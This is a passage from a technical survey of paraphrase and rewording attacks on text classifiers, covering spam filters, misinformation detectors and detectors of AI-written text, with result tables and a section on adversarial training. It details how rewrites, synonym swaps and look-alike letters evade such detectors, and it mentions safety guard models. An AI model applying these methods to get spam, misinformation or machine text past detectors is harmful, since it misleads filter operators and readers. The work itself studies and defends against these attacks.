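3. If that is not enough, the attack lists up to 15 replacements for each word. These must pass the same similarity limit, and on news and reviews a language model must also find the new text neither much more nor much less probable than the old one (within a factor of about 7).
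4. The gradient-guided search replaces up to 20% of the words.

The attack does not use gradients for sentences because a paraphrase usually changes the number of words, so gradients from the old text may no longer match the right positions in the new one. The language-model check was not used on the emails because they contained too many corrupted words for it to be useful.

Lei and colleagues illustrate the sequence with a message about software. The sentence step changes "Proves I can build the ISOs" to "Proves you are able to build the ISOs", which turns a claim about the writer into one about the reader. The word step then changes "provides" to "offers", which is harmless.

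Paraphrasing sentences helped most when the attack could change few words. When it could change 10% of the words in a Yelp review but could not paraphrase sentences, it succeeded about 5% of the time against the recurrent classifier. When it could also paraphrase up to 60% of the sentences beforehand, its success rate rose to almost 60%.

### Results on news, spam and Yelp reviews

The tests used three collections: 6,336 real and fake news articles, about 75,000 emails, and nearly 600,000 one-star and five-star Yelp reviews. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy before and after the attack. The last column is for an older greedy attack by Kuleshov and colleagues, which replaces only individual words. Lei and colleagues reimplemented it with their own lists of replacement words and let it change up to half the words in each text.

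| Data | Classifier | Before | After the joint attack | After the older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Convolutional | 93.1% | 35.4% | 70.5% |
| News | Recurrent | 93.3% | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| Spam | Convolutional | 99.1% | 48.6% | 63.5% |
| Spam | Recurrent | 99.7% | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| Yelp | Convolutional | 93.6% | 23.1% | 41.2% |
| Yelp | Recurrent | 96.4% | 30.0% | 29.2% |

If the texts that a classifier already got wrong stayed wrong, these figures correspond to success rates between 51% and 82%. The joint attack did more damage in five of the six cases, and the older attack did slightly more on Yelp reviews with the recurrent classifier. Lei and colleagues stress that their attack replaces fewer words, which is true of the word step. But a reworded sentence may keep few of its original words, so the total change is not necessarily smaller.

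These results are from 2019 against small networks, so we can infer little from them about how a current classifier would perform. They also depend heavily on the setting. Chen and colleagues' later attacks on spam emails almost always failed, while this one succeeded on more than half. The spam figures also count both missed spam and blocked legitimate mail, but only missed spam helps a spammer.

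The success rates also count texts whose meaning has changed. One news article about the 2016 Brussels bombings says that authorities believe five men "played a part" in the attack, while the altered version says that five people "took a shot" in it. The two phrases do not mean the same thing, but the classifier went from 100% confidence that the article was real to 71% confidence that it was fake.

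### The check with five readers

Five people labelled 60 texts, half original and half altered, and the majority vote counted as their answer. They also rated how likely it was that a person had written each text, from 1 to 5. The complete figures are in a 2019 presentation by Lei and colleagues.

| Measure | News | Spam | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, original texts | 70% | 80% | 100% |
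| Correct labels, altered texts | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Average rating, original texts | 3.06 | 3.23 | 1.93 |
| Average rating, altered texts | 3.13 | 3.10 | 2.10 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that the altered texts are coherent and faithful to the originals. The labels for Yelp reviews and emails support this, at least as to whether the texts kept their correct category. On news, accuracy fell to 50%, which is what guessing would give if real and fake articles were equally common. The fall may mean little, because if the 60 texts were evenly divided among the three collections, each percentage rests on ten texts and the difference is two articles. Readers also cannot reliably tell fake news from real without checking the facts, so the news labels are a poor test of whether the meaning survived.

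The ratings are weak evidence that the attack is covert. Readers rated altered and original texts about the same, which suggests that they did not find the altered ones more artificial. But they gave even genuine Yelp reviews an average of only 1.93, so they apparently doubted that people had written those either.

### Other ways to produce candidates

A search can only find paraphrases that are on its list of candidates. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* notes that attacks that edit one word at a time largely rule out complex rewording or a change of style. Researchers have therefore tried several ways to generate whole sentences.

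Iyyer and colleagues' network rewrites a sentence to fit a grammatical template. An attacker can use it to rephrase a message as a question, a command or a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause, and submit each version to the classifier. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues looked for rewriting rules that preserve meaning across many texts. Such a rule might expand "isn't" to "is not" wherever it occurs, so finding one rule gives the attacker many altered texts.

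Style transfer rewrites a text in a different style while keeping its content. Qi and colleagues' 2021 attack used a model with five styles, including a biblical style. Back-translation also rewords sentences, by translating a text into another language and back. *destroR* (2025) uses it alongside paraphrase to attack classifiers of Bangla text.

These generators are not designed around the classifier under attack. They produce varied sentences, and the attacker hopes that one of them works. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, call this a lack of targeting and correct it with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. They started with FLAN-T5, a language model from Google, and trained it to paraphrase on about 77,000 sentence pairs that shared a meaning but few words. They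 then rewarded each paraphrase $x'$ of a text $x$ with correct label $y$ by

$$r=\tfrac12\big(1-p(y\mid x')\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{MI}(x,x').$$

The first part is high when the classifier assigns a low probability to the correct label. The second, mutual implication, is high when a separate model predicts that each text implies the other. Kassem and Saad chose it because ordinary similarity measures can give high scores to texts that differ in meaning. One widely used measure gives a high score to "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop".

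Because the reward adds its two parts together, a paraphrase that reverses the meaning can get nearly half the maximum for confusing the classifier, and an exact copy of the original can get about as much for its faithfulness. Kassem and Saad then discard the worst cases, which are texts with a mutual implication below 50%.

*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, also from 2024, builds the checks into the reward. The reward grows with the drop in the classifier's confidence, but it is zero if the paraphrase fails any check on meaning, contradiction, grammar or length. A paraphrase that copies the original or reverses its meaning therefore gets no reward, as long as the checks work. Both projects also penalise the model for moving too far from the ordinary paraphraser it started as, because its sentences might otherwise become incoherent.

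A model trained this way will exploit whatever the checks miss. This one learned to soften its paraphrases by adding words such as "however" at the beginning or end, and the researchers had to forbid this. Some of the examples they list as successes are still faulty. In one original, net sales decreased "to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million". In several paraphrases, sales "were limited to" the new figure, which is a reasonable way to make bad news sound neutral, but some of these also end at "EUR 59", cutting off ".9 million".

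After training, the model produces a paraphrase in milliseconds, while a word-by-word search may take minutes or hours. On short film reviews and financial news, it succeeded much more often than the untrained paraphraser and comparable word-level attacks. But it had 48 attempts at each text and needed only one valid paraphrase that fooled the classifier, so an attacker who could submit only a few messages before a filter's operator noticed would succeed less often.

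The training also needs the classifier's confidence score for every paraphrase the model tries, which the operator of a real filter may not reveal. An attacker could train against a substitute classifier. Kassem and Saad report that what their model learned from one classifier also worked on others for the same data, although their aim was to find weaknesses in the classifiers and use them for retraining. Large language models have since removed much of the need for special training, because they can reword a text on request.

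## Rewriting by language models and its measured effect

Because a general language model can rewrite a whole article on request, a hundred candidate versions cost an attacker little more than one.

### Plain and selected paraphrase

In a plain paraphrase, someone asks a model to reword a text and uses the output as it is. The rewording isn't aimed at any classifier, and someone tidying up an email may not know that one exists. In a selected paraphrase, an attacker generates many versions and uses the classifier's outputs to choose among them.

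Success rates for the two are not comparable. Suppose that each rewrite of a text has a probability $p$ of changing the label, and that the rewrites succeed or fail independently. An attacker who can test $k$ of them then succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each rewrite succeeds with probability $p = 0.1$, independently of the others, at least one of ten succeeds about 65% of the time. The real gain is smaller, because some texts change label under almost any rewording and others under none. Still, a classifier that withstands most plain paraphrases may fail against an attacker who keeps trying. This attacker is limited by the number of rewrites they can test against the classifier.

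### Misinformation classifiers and a limit of 50 queries

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents TREPAT, an attack designed for a limited number of queries to the classifier. Social media platforms do not disclose how many posts they accept from one user, but estimates range from 10 to 100 a day, so the researchers allowed 50 queries per text. An open language model with 7 billion parameters rewrites the text piece by piece. One version submits these rewrites unchanged. The other splits them into small changes, such as "rise of" to "surge in", and uses beam search to combine the changes that most reduce the classifier's confidence.

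The four tasks were recognising propaganda in single sentences, checking a claim against evidence, detecting rumours in Twitter threads and identifying hyperpartisan (strongly one-sided) news articles. The table gives the share of texts whose label changed. The "word swaps" column shows results for BERT-ATTACK, an older method that replaces individual words.

| Task | Average length in words | BERT, word swaps | BERT, whole rewrites | BERT, small changes | Gemma 7B, whole rewrites | Gemma 7B, small changes |
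|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 34.6% | 56.3% | 38.7% | 74.8% | 39.2% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 30.9% | 64.4% | 44.4% | 54.8% | 34.1% |
| Rumours | 320 | 5.3% | 17.1% | 14.2% | 21.9% | 18.3% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 0.0% | 30.0% | 18.5% | 23.3% | 12.8% |

BERT-ATTACK failed on every news article because it starts by removing each word in turn to see which ones matter, and on a long article this uses up all 50 allowed queries before the attack has changed anything. When Przybyła and colleagues raised the limit to 250 queries, the word-level method BeamAttack overtook TREPAT.

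Whole rewrites changed the most labels but often changed the meaning too. When Gemma was the target, rewritten propaganda sentences had an average similarity to the originals of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the small changes. The 74.8% therefore probably includes many sentences that no longer make the same point. On news articles, the similarity was above 0.9 for both versions, partly because the successful attacks left most of each article untouched.

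Two linguists compared TREPAT's output with that of the best rival attack on 350 texts, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's output closer to the original meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. The results for naturalness were nearly even, with TREPAT preferred in 40% of fact-checking cases and 52% to 59% of cases in the other tasks. These comparisons don't measure how many of the altered texts a reader would accept as faithful.

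One example from the comparison shows why it favoured rewriting. The original claim was that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American film from 1986. BERT-ATTACK changed the year to 1987, which makes the claim false, so the classifier's new label may well be correct. TREPAT wrote "american 1986 american movie", which is clumsy but still true.

The attack also received the classifier's numerical score, which a platform would not usually reveal, so a real attacker with 50 attempts would probably do worse. Przybyła and colleagues chose this setup partly so that the method would help filter operators more than attackers.

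### Are newer classifiers harder to mislead?

Most of the attacks covered so far targeted BERT or smaller, older networks. Gemma 7B, a much larger language model that Przybyła and colleagues trained for each task, was not consistently more robust. Whole rewrites misled it less often than they misled BERT on fact-checking and news, but more often on propaganda and rumours.

Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, tested fake-news detectors with a looser kind of paraphrase. They instructed a language model to rewrite real articles in a negative tone and fake ones in a positive tone without changing any facts. They did not select the rewrites by their effect on a classifier. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number out of 100, before and after the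 rewriting. PolitiFact contains political news, with 90 test articles, and GossipCop covers celebrity gossip.

| Classifier | PolitiFact, before | PolitiFact, after | GossipCop, before | GossipCop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.3 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 58.0 |
| SheepDog | 89.9 | 78.4 | 77.1 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 | 67.7 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.4 | 53.3 | 46.8 | 41.4 |

RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT, and SheepDog is a version of RoBERTa that its developers had trained on restyled articles. Llama and Qwen are general language models that had no training on fake news and were only asked whether an article was fake or real. These two lost only 4 to 5.5 points, but they started much lower, and on GossipCop they were close to guessing even before the attack. SheepDog was still the most accurate of the four after the attack.

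Llama's small loss also depended on the tone. When Tahmasebi and colleagues rewrote every PolitiFact article in a neutral tone instead, Llama's score fell from 72.7 to 59.3. Of the 22 fake articles it had correctly identified in their original form, it now labelled 10 real. It apparently treated a calm tone as a sign of honest reporting. An expert checked ten of the neutral versions and found the facts intact in all of them, whereas some of the negative versions had altered quotations.

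Neither experiment supports the idea that a language model is robust to paraphrase simply because it is larger or newer. But Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 are small models from 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 may classify articles by their content much more reliably.

### Five types of text

Detectors of AI-written text face a different problem, because a language model's paraphrase is itself AI-written text. Zha, Min and Shanu (2025), in *PADBen*, set out to explain why such a paraphrase could pass as human. They distinguish five types of text:

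1. Text that a person wrote
2. Text that a language model generated
3. Human text that a person paraphrased
4. Human text that a language model paraphrased
5. Machine text that a language model paraphrased, either once or three times

When a model paraphrases machine text, a machine has produced both the draft and the final wording. The result can keep the patterns that detectors use to identify machine text, even after several rounds of paraphrasing. If a person wrote the original, the ideas and their order are still human and only the wording comes from the model, so the text contains evidence of both human and machine authorship.

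Zha and colleagues had a model paraphrase human texts ten times in succession and measured how far the results moved from the originals in an embedding space. The distance grew steadily, from 0.085 after two rounds to 0.134 after ten. The researchers therefore rejected their hypothesis that repeated paraphrasing would make text more like human writing.

They then gave 11 detectors pairs of sentences to tell apart. The scores below are AUROC values. In the first row, this is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

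| What the detector had to tell apart | RADAR | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Human text and machine text | 0.910 | 0.787 |
| Human text and machine text paraphrased three times | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Human text paraphrased by a person and by a model | 0.728 | 0.638 |
| Human text and machine text, each paraphrased by a model | 0.748 | 0.503 |
| Machine text paraphrased once and three times | 0.526 | 0.476 |

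In tests by Zha and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT lost much of its accuracy on repeatedly paraphrased text, but RADAR's score hardly changed, perhaps because its developers trained it against a paraphraser. RADAR's result doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that detectors "fail catastrophically" against such text. The other nine detectors, seven of them general language models instructed to act as detectors, were near or below chance even in the first row of results, so paraphrasing could not lower their scores much further.

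RADAR is less useful in practice than its high score suggests. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human sentences, it caught only 14% of the machine sentences, with or without the three rounds of paraphrase. This low rate is partly due to the shortness of the texts. *Attacking Only Half the Data* reports that Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate, also at a 1% false-positive threshold, fell from 72% to 32% when the researchers cut documents to 50 words.

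The last two rows test whether a detector can identify the history of a text that a model has reworded, which these detectors were not designed to do. None of the five tasks compares untouched human writing with human writing that a model has paraphrased, which is the comparison a teacher who allows no AI assistance would want.

### Whose draft the model rewrites

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, made this comparison with 1,800 human texts of 150 to 500 words from news, stories and web pages. Four small open models each generated a new text on the same topic as the human text, rewrote the human text, and rewrote their own generated text. The table gives the share of texts each detector flagged at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the human originals.

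| Detector | Machine text | Machine text, rewritten | Human text, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

The origin of the draft seems to affect detection far more than whether a model produced the final wording. Perrone and Romano do not attribute this purely to origin, because the models changed human drafts much more than their own. Some of the machine text may have remained detectable because it was only lightly rewritten. However, the heavier rewriting of human text introduced more of the model's own wording, which should make detection easier.

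*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Across eight language models and five kinds of writing, AI-generated text had higher entropy (a measure of unpredictability) and a more varied vocabulary than human text. When a model edited human writing, entropy fell and vocabulary became only slightly more varied. A detector that relies on high entropy and varied vocabulary would therefore miss much edited text.

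A single plain paraphrase of machine text has a modest effect on most detectors. *Attacking Only Half the Data* tested nine of them on documents that DIPPER, a dedicated paraphrasing model, had reworded once. All nine flagged fewer machine documents at the 1% threshold. The share flagged fell from 74% to 68% for Binoculars, from 69% to 59% for Fast-DetectGPT, and from 41% to 18% for Lastde, another detector based on word probabilities.

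Yet AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, including Binoculars, which went from 0.854 to 0.935. Both results are possible because paraphrasing made the machine documents' scores more uniform. Documents that had looked human probably scored higher, which improves the overall ranking, while others that had been well above the threshold dropped below it. Researchers who reported only AUROC would conclude that paraphrasing had helped Binoculars, although the detector caught fewer texts.

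Detection can depend more on which model wrote the text than on whether it was paraphrased. The detector Binoculars separated unaltered ChatGPT text from human text perfectly, but it scored 0.430, worse than guessing, on randomly sampled output from MPT, an older model. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* reports that combinations of detectors that included Binoculars performed best overall but also lost the most performance under attack. Earlier work reviewed in *Attacking Only Half the Data* found that paraphrasers built for evasion weaken detectors more than one ordinary paraphrase does.

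### Paraphrase compared with other attacks

In the broadest comparison, paraphrase was far from the strongest attack. *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection* (Macko, Moro and colleagues, 2024) tested 10 methods of disguising machine text against 37 detectors in 11 languages, using news articles generated by eight language models. An attack succeeded if a detector that had flagged an article no longer flagged it after the change. The attacks received no feedback from the detectors.

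| Method | Average over 11 languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters, full set | 58% | 68% |
| Look-alike letters, nine letters only | 51% | 61% |
| Pegasus, a sentence paraphraser | 36% | 17% |
| Back-translation (two systems) | 27% each | 27% and 20% |
| DIPPER | 23% | 14% |
| ChatGPT paraphrase | 18% | 12% |
| Synonyms from an English dictionary | 9% | 33% |

Look-alike letters, a covert disguise, were least effective in Chinese, at 25%, probably because the method can replace fewer Chinese characters. The 58% figure applies to detectors that take no precautions, since a program can convert the letters back before classification. It cannot reverse a paraphrase this way, because nothing in the text marks which words are new.

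The averages also overstate how well the dedicated paraphrasers work. Macko and colleagues found no multilingual paraphrasing model, so they used Pegasus and DIPPER on languages neither was intended for. Pegasus succeeded 53% of the time in Portuguese but only 17% in English. Some of the difference may come from poor output that no longer resembled the text a detector had learned to recognise, and a reader might reject such output. ChatGPT, which handles many languages, had a lower average success rate than either.

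In English, synonym replacement evaded detection better than all the paraphrasers. *Attacking Only Half the Data* similarly reports that replacing about a fifth of the words lowered Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%. Machine text consists largely of probable words, and a model's paraphrase replaces them with other probable words. A dictionary synonym is often less probable, and detectors based on word probabilities treat improbable words as a sign of human writing. Detectors trained on examples, such as RADAR, were much less affected. A likely drawback of synonym replacement is that readers notice odd synonyms more easily than fluent rewrites.

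### When the correct label is disputable

A faithful paraphrase normally keeps the correct label of the original, but some labels depend on the wording itself. Propaganda, for instance, often uses loaded language. If a rewrite turns "the regime's stooges" into "government officials", the sentence may still refer to the same people but no longer be propaganda. Some of TREPAT's successes on propaganda and hyperpartisan news may have changed the correct label in this way. The linguists judged meaning and naturalness, and were instructed not to assess credibility.

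Authorship causes the most difficulty, because a paraphrase changes who chose the words. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, compare this problem to the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship once every plank has been replaced. They trained a classifier to tell which of seven authors, one human and six language models, had written a text, and then had ChatGPT paraphrase the texts. On the same paraphrased texts, this classifier's F1 score fell by 57% if the original author counted as correct, but by only about 7% if ChatGPT counted as the author of everything it had paraphrased.

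Whether a paraphrased text should be credited to its original author or its paraphraser depends on the purpose. Tripto and colleagues argue that the original author should keep the credit when ideas matter most, as in a scientific article, but that a heavily paraphrased text should count as the paraphraser's when the question is whether AI produced the wording. They also consider shared authorship. Even for a simple choice between human and AI, the better-fitting answer varied with the kind of writing. After ChatGPT paraphrased news texts, one detector scored 0.83 if they were still credited to their original author and 0.60 if they were credited to ChatGPT. On informal answers from a Reddit forum, the scores were 0.51 and 0.88.

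When a detector flags a human text that a model has paraphrased, some researchers count this as an error and others as a success. *Attacking Only Half the Data* reports that Binoculars flagged 14% of the human documents that DIPPER had paraphrased, and counts these as false accusations. Perrone and Romano found that Binoculars flagged 15% of the human texts that a model had rewritten, and counted these as successes and the other 85% as misses. Macko and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out altered human texts.

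Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, show how much depends on definitions that researchers often leave unstated. Under one common definition, a document counts as AI-generated if

$$\frac{\text{number of tokens from AI}}{\text{total number of tokens}}\ge\tau,$$

where tokens are words or parts of words and $\tau$ is a threshold that someone has to choose. If AI supplied 30% of an essay, the essay is AI-generated when $\tau$ is 0.2 and human when it is 0.5. Dycke and colleagues give human wording that AI has corrected a third label, "mixed", which doesn't count towards the share. A person's essay that a model has paraphrased throughout might then have an AI share close to zero, although the model chose much of its wording.

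Other definitions depend on why the writer used AI, so asking it to correct the grammar may be acceptable while asking it to write the argument may not be. A detector that receives only the finished text cannot determine which request the writer made.

When a machine paraphrases machine text, no person has written any of it, so the correct label is clear if it depends on how the text was produced. Dycke and colleagues also describe definitions based on whether a passage resembles a reference collection of human writing, regardless of who or what produced it. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated paraphrasing guided by samples of human writing can, under certain mathematical conditions, bring machine text closer and closer to the human pattern. The paraphrasing in Zha and colleagues' experiment was unguided and had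 no such target. Text that reaches the human pattern has evaded the detector if the label depends on origin, but "human" is the correct label if it depends on resemblance.

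## Training classifiers to withstand paraphrase

Adversarial training means retraining a classifier on attacked texts paired with their correct labels. It has four steps:

1. Attack the classifier using texts from its own training data, and keep the altered versions that mislead it.
2. Give each altered text its correct label, which is normally the label of the original.
3. Add these texts to the training data and retrain the classifier.
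4. Attack the retrained classifier and measure how often the attack still succeeds.

The last step requires a new attack, because a classifier can learn the particular texts in its training data and still be as easy to mislead with new ones.

Suppose the operator of the spam filter in the watches example adds many messages like "Affordable watches, delivery included, order today" to the training data and labels them spam. The filter learns by counting words, so the weights of "affordable", "included" and "order" rise and it blocks the message next time. But a genuine shop email saying that delivery is included now gets a higher spam score too. The added messages also don't help the filter catch "Low-cost timepieces, posted at no charge", which shares no words with them.

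### The min–max formula

Researchers usually write the aim of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in P(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $P(x)$ is the set of permitted rewordings of a text $x$, including $x$ itself. The loss $L$ is large when the classifier gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The maximum represents the attacker, who picks the rewording that causes the largest loss. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over all labelled texts, and the minimum represents the developer, who chooses $\theta$ to make the average as low as possible.

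For example, a classifier might give the correct label a probability of 90% on the original text, 80% on one rewording and 20% on another. With the usual loss, $-\ln p$, the losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 1.61. Ordinary training is meant to reduce the loss on the original text, 0.11, while adversarial training is meant to reduce the largest loss, 1.61.

In practice, training only approximates the formula. The attacker's search rarely finds the worst rewording, and the worst rewording changes as the classifier learns. A thorough method therefore generates new attacks throughout training, while one that needs less computation attacks the original classifier once and retrains on the results.

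### Retraining on the joint sentence and word attack

Lei and colleagues used the method that needs less computation. They ran their attack on a random 20% of the training texts, added the altered texts to the training set with corrected labels, and retrained the classifier. The table gives accuracy before and after retraining.

| Data | Classifier | Ordinary texts | Attacked texts |
|---|---|---|---|
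| News | Recurrent (LSTM) | 93.3% → 94.5% | 16.5% → 32.7% |
| Spam | Recurrent (LSTM) | 99.7% → 99.5% | 31.1% → 50.1% |
| Yelp | Recurrent (LSTM) | 96.4% → 97.3% | 30.0% → 46.7% |
| News | Convolutional | 93.1% → 93.8% | 35.4% → 40.0% |
| Spam | Convolutional | 99.1% → 99.2% | 48.6% → 54.2% |
| Yelp | Convolutional | 93.6% → 94.9% | 23.1% → 44.4% |

Accuracy under attack rose after retraining in every case, by 5 to 21 percentage points, but most of the vulnerability remained. Assuming that texts a classifier already got wrong stayed wrong, the attack's success rate was 51% to 82% before retraining and 45% to 65% afterwards. The retrained recurrent classifier still mislabelled two thirds of the attacked news articles.

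Lingfei Wu told TechTalks that the researchers were surprised that retraining also improved "generalizability", meaning accuracy on unseen ordinary texts. The table shows this improvement in five of the six cases, but most of the gains are small. The news test set had only 1,000 articles, so the gains there amount to 7 and 12 more articles classified correctly. The gains on Yelp, with 38,000 test reviews, are less likely to be due to chance. The exception was the recurrent classifier on spam, whose error rate rose from 0.3% to 0.5%, a difference that matters in a filter handling millions of messages.

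The retrained classifiers also had more text to learn from, so the gains may have come from extra variety in the data rather than from the attack. Wu similarly called paraphrasing a good way to improve a model, even for people not concerned about attacks.

### When the added texts are poor

Adversarial training depends on the altered text still deserving its original label. If the attack has changed the meaning, the correction in step 2 teaches the classifier something false. In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed a film's "powerful" story to a "pompous" one. Adding this review to the training data as favourable would teach the classifier to treat "pompous" as praise.

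Morris and colleagues tested how adding altered texts to the training data affects BERT, using 9,595 short film reviews. TextFooler produced 7,382 altered reviews that misled the classifier, while a version with stricter constraints on meaning and grammar produced only 825. They added each set to a separate copy of the training data and trained five models on each. TextFooler's texts lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews and the stricter version's texts raised it, but both effects were small. The two sets differed in size as well as quality, with TextFooler's about nine times as large.

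Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. This agrees with an earlier result by Alzantot and colleagues but contradicts Jin and colleagues, who reported that training on TextFooler's output helped. Morris and colleagues found that robustness varied considerably between training runs, even with the same data. They suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each data set and happened to get a favourable result.

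Kassem and Saad made a similar comparison with whole paraphrases. They retrained five classifiers on the output of Iyyer and colleagues' grammatical rewriter, Qi and colleagues' style transfer and their own paraphraser, which targets the classifier. These are the classifiers' accuracies on ordinary short film reviews:

| Classifier | No added texts | Grammatical paraphrases | Style transfer | Targeted paraphrases |
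|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.9% | 89.7% | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| BERT-large | 91.4% | 90.7% | 90.2% | 92.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 94.3% | 92.3% | 91.8% | 94.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.7% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 94.7% |
| DeBERTa-large | 94.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 95.8% |

The fall to 49.9% is probably due to a failed training run. Two different sets of added texts led to exactly the same score, as would happen if the classifier had stopped learning and gave every review the same label. The grammatical paraphrases and the style transfer lowered the other four classifiers' scores by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points.

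The quality of the texts is a likely explanation. Three people checked about 30 altered reviews from each system and found that the original label still fitted 72% of the targeted paraphrases, 52% of the grammatical ones and 32% of the style transfers. Accuracy followed the same order for every classifier except the one that failed.

Kassem and Saad also tried plain paraphrases, which their system produced before they trained it to mislead a classifier. This comparison helps separate the effect of the attack from the effect of more varied data. On a news topic classification task, targeted paraphrases raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.49 percentage points, while plain ones changed it by −0.07 to +0.24 points. Targeting seems to help a little, but neither kind of paraphrase made much difference.

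Training with targeted paraphrases raised accuracy on attacked texts by 3 to 13 points, to between 42% and 49%. Training with style transfers raised accuracy on style-transferred texts by 9 to 28 points, but this may not be a real improvement. In the human check, the original label no longer fitted most of the style-transferred reviews. A classifier that assigns the original label to such a text may have learned to reproduce the attack's labelling errors.

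Developers can discard paraphrases that stray too far from the original meaning before training. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, kept only paraphrases with a similarity to the original of at least 0.85. Lower limits let in texts with altered meanings, while higher ones removed too much of the variety that makes paraphrases useful for training. Similarity scores are imperfect, so some misleading examples will get through any such filter.

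### Why robustness may not carry over

In the formula, $P(x)$ contains every permitted rewording, but in practice developers replace this set with the outputs of their chosen paraphraser. A classifier can then lower its loss by learning patterns specific to that paraphraser, such as the synonyms or sentence openings it uses most often. These patterns may not help if an attacker chooses a different paraphraser.

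*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested models that assign scores to texts, including rerankers, which order search results by relevance. Training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent protection as the researchers increased the strength of the training. It also made rerankers more vulnerable to simple edits and to word swaps chosen with the model's gradient. Training on such swaps worked better against other swaps, but did not reliably protect models against attacks that insert new content.

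*destroR* reports more encouraging results for classifiers of Bangla text. Training on one attack also lowered the success rates of others, which the paper attributes to patterns the attacks share. A paraphrasing attack succeeded 16.4% of the time after training on paraphrases alone, and 14.1% after training on all five attacks in the study. Training on all five reduced the success rate of BAE, the strongest attack, from 56.2% to 51.7%. The study did not yet include a matched test of classifiers without adversarial training, so it cannot show how much the training helped overall. The choice of classifier mattered more than the mix of attacks used in training, since BAE succeeded 40.2% of the time against one model and 64.2% against another.

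Robustness can carry over to a new attack that resembles the one used in training. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) trained detectors on text paraphrased once, and they held up against text paraphrased twice. Training on twice-paraphrased text added little. This robustness is useful against someone who runs a text through a paraphraser repeatedly, but a second pass is a milder test than a new paraphraser that rewrites text differently.

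Another approach is to train for consistency. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) does this for guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether an AI system's answer is safe. A language model writes several paraphrases of each answer, and a language model then checks them and discards those that change the meaning. The guard model is then trained to treat the remaining versions alike. No person has to label the answers, but a guard model can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it calls a dangerous answer safe in every wording. The paraphrases also come from a particular generator, so the guard model may still fail on paraphrases from others.

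### RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphraser

Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, came closer to the min–max formula by training an attacker and a defender together. Their defender is a detector of AI-written text, and their attacker is a language model that paraphrases such text to make it look human. The training repeats three steps:

1. The paraphraser rewrites machine-written texts.
2. The detector scores the rewrites, and the paraphraser adjusts itself to earn higher "human" scores.
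3. The detector trains on human texts, the original machine texts and the new paraphrases.

If $D(x)$ is the probability the detector gives to a text being human, the detector tries to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}\log D(x_h)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log\big(1-D(x_m)\big)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log\big(1-D(G(x_m))\big).$$

Here $x_h$ is a human text, $x_m$ a machine text and $G(x_m)$ its paraphrase. The three terms penalise the detector for classifying a human text as machine-written, a machine text as human-written and a paraphrased machine text as human-written. There are two machine texts for every human one, so Hu and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.5 to balance the two classes.

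The paraphraser's reward depends only on the detector's score, not on whether the paraphrase keeps the original meaning. This would produce many wrong labels when training a film-review classifier, but it does less harm here because a machine's paraphrase of machine-written text is still machine-written, even if it garbles the content.

Averaged over eight language models and four text collections, RADAR's AUROC was 0.856 on machine text that had not been paraphrased, compared with 0.904 for the best rival. When GPT-3.5, which was not used in training, paraphrased the text, RADAR scored 0.857 and the best rival 0.651, so RADAR's robustness carried over to at least one new paraphraser. It scored higher, 0.922, against the paraphraser it was trained with.

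Later tests confirm that paraphrasing machine text barely affects RADAR. The last two columns give the share of machine texts RADAR caught at a threshold where it wrongly flags 1% of human texts.

| Test | AUROC, before paraphrase | AUROC, after | Caught, before | Caught, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
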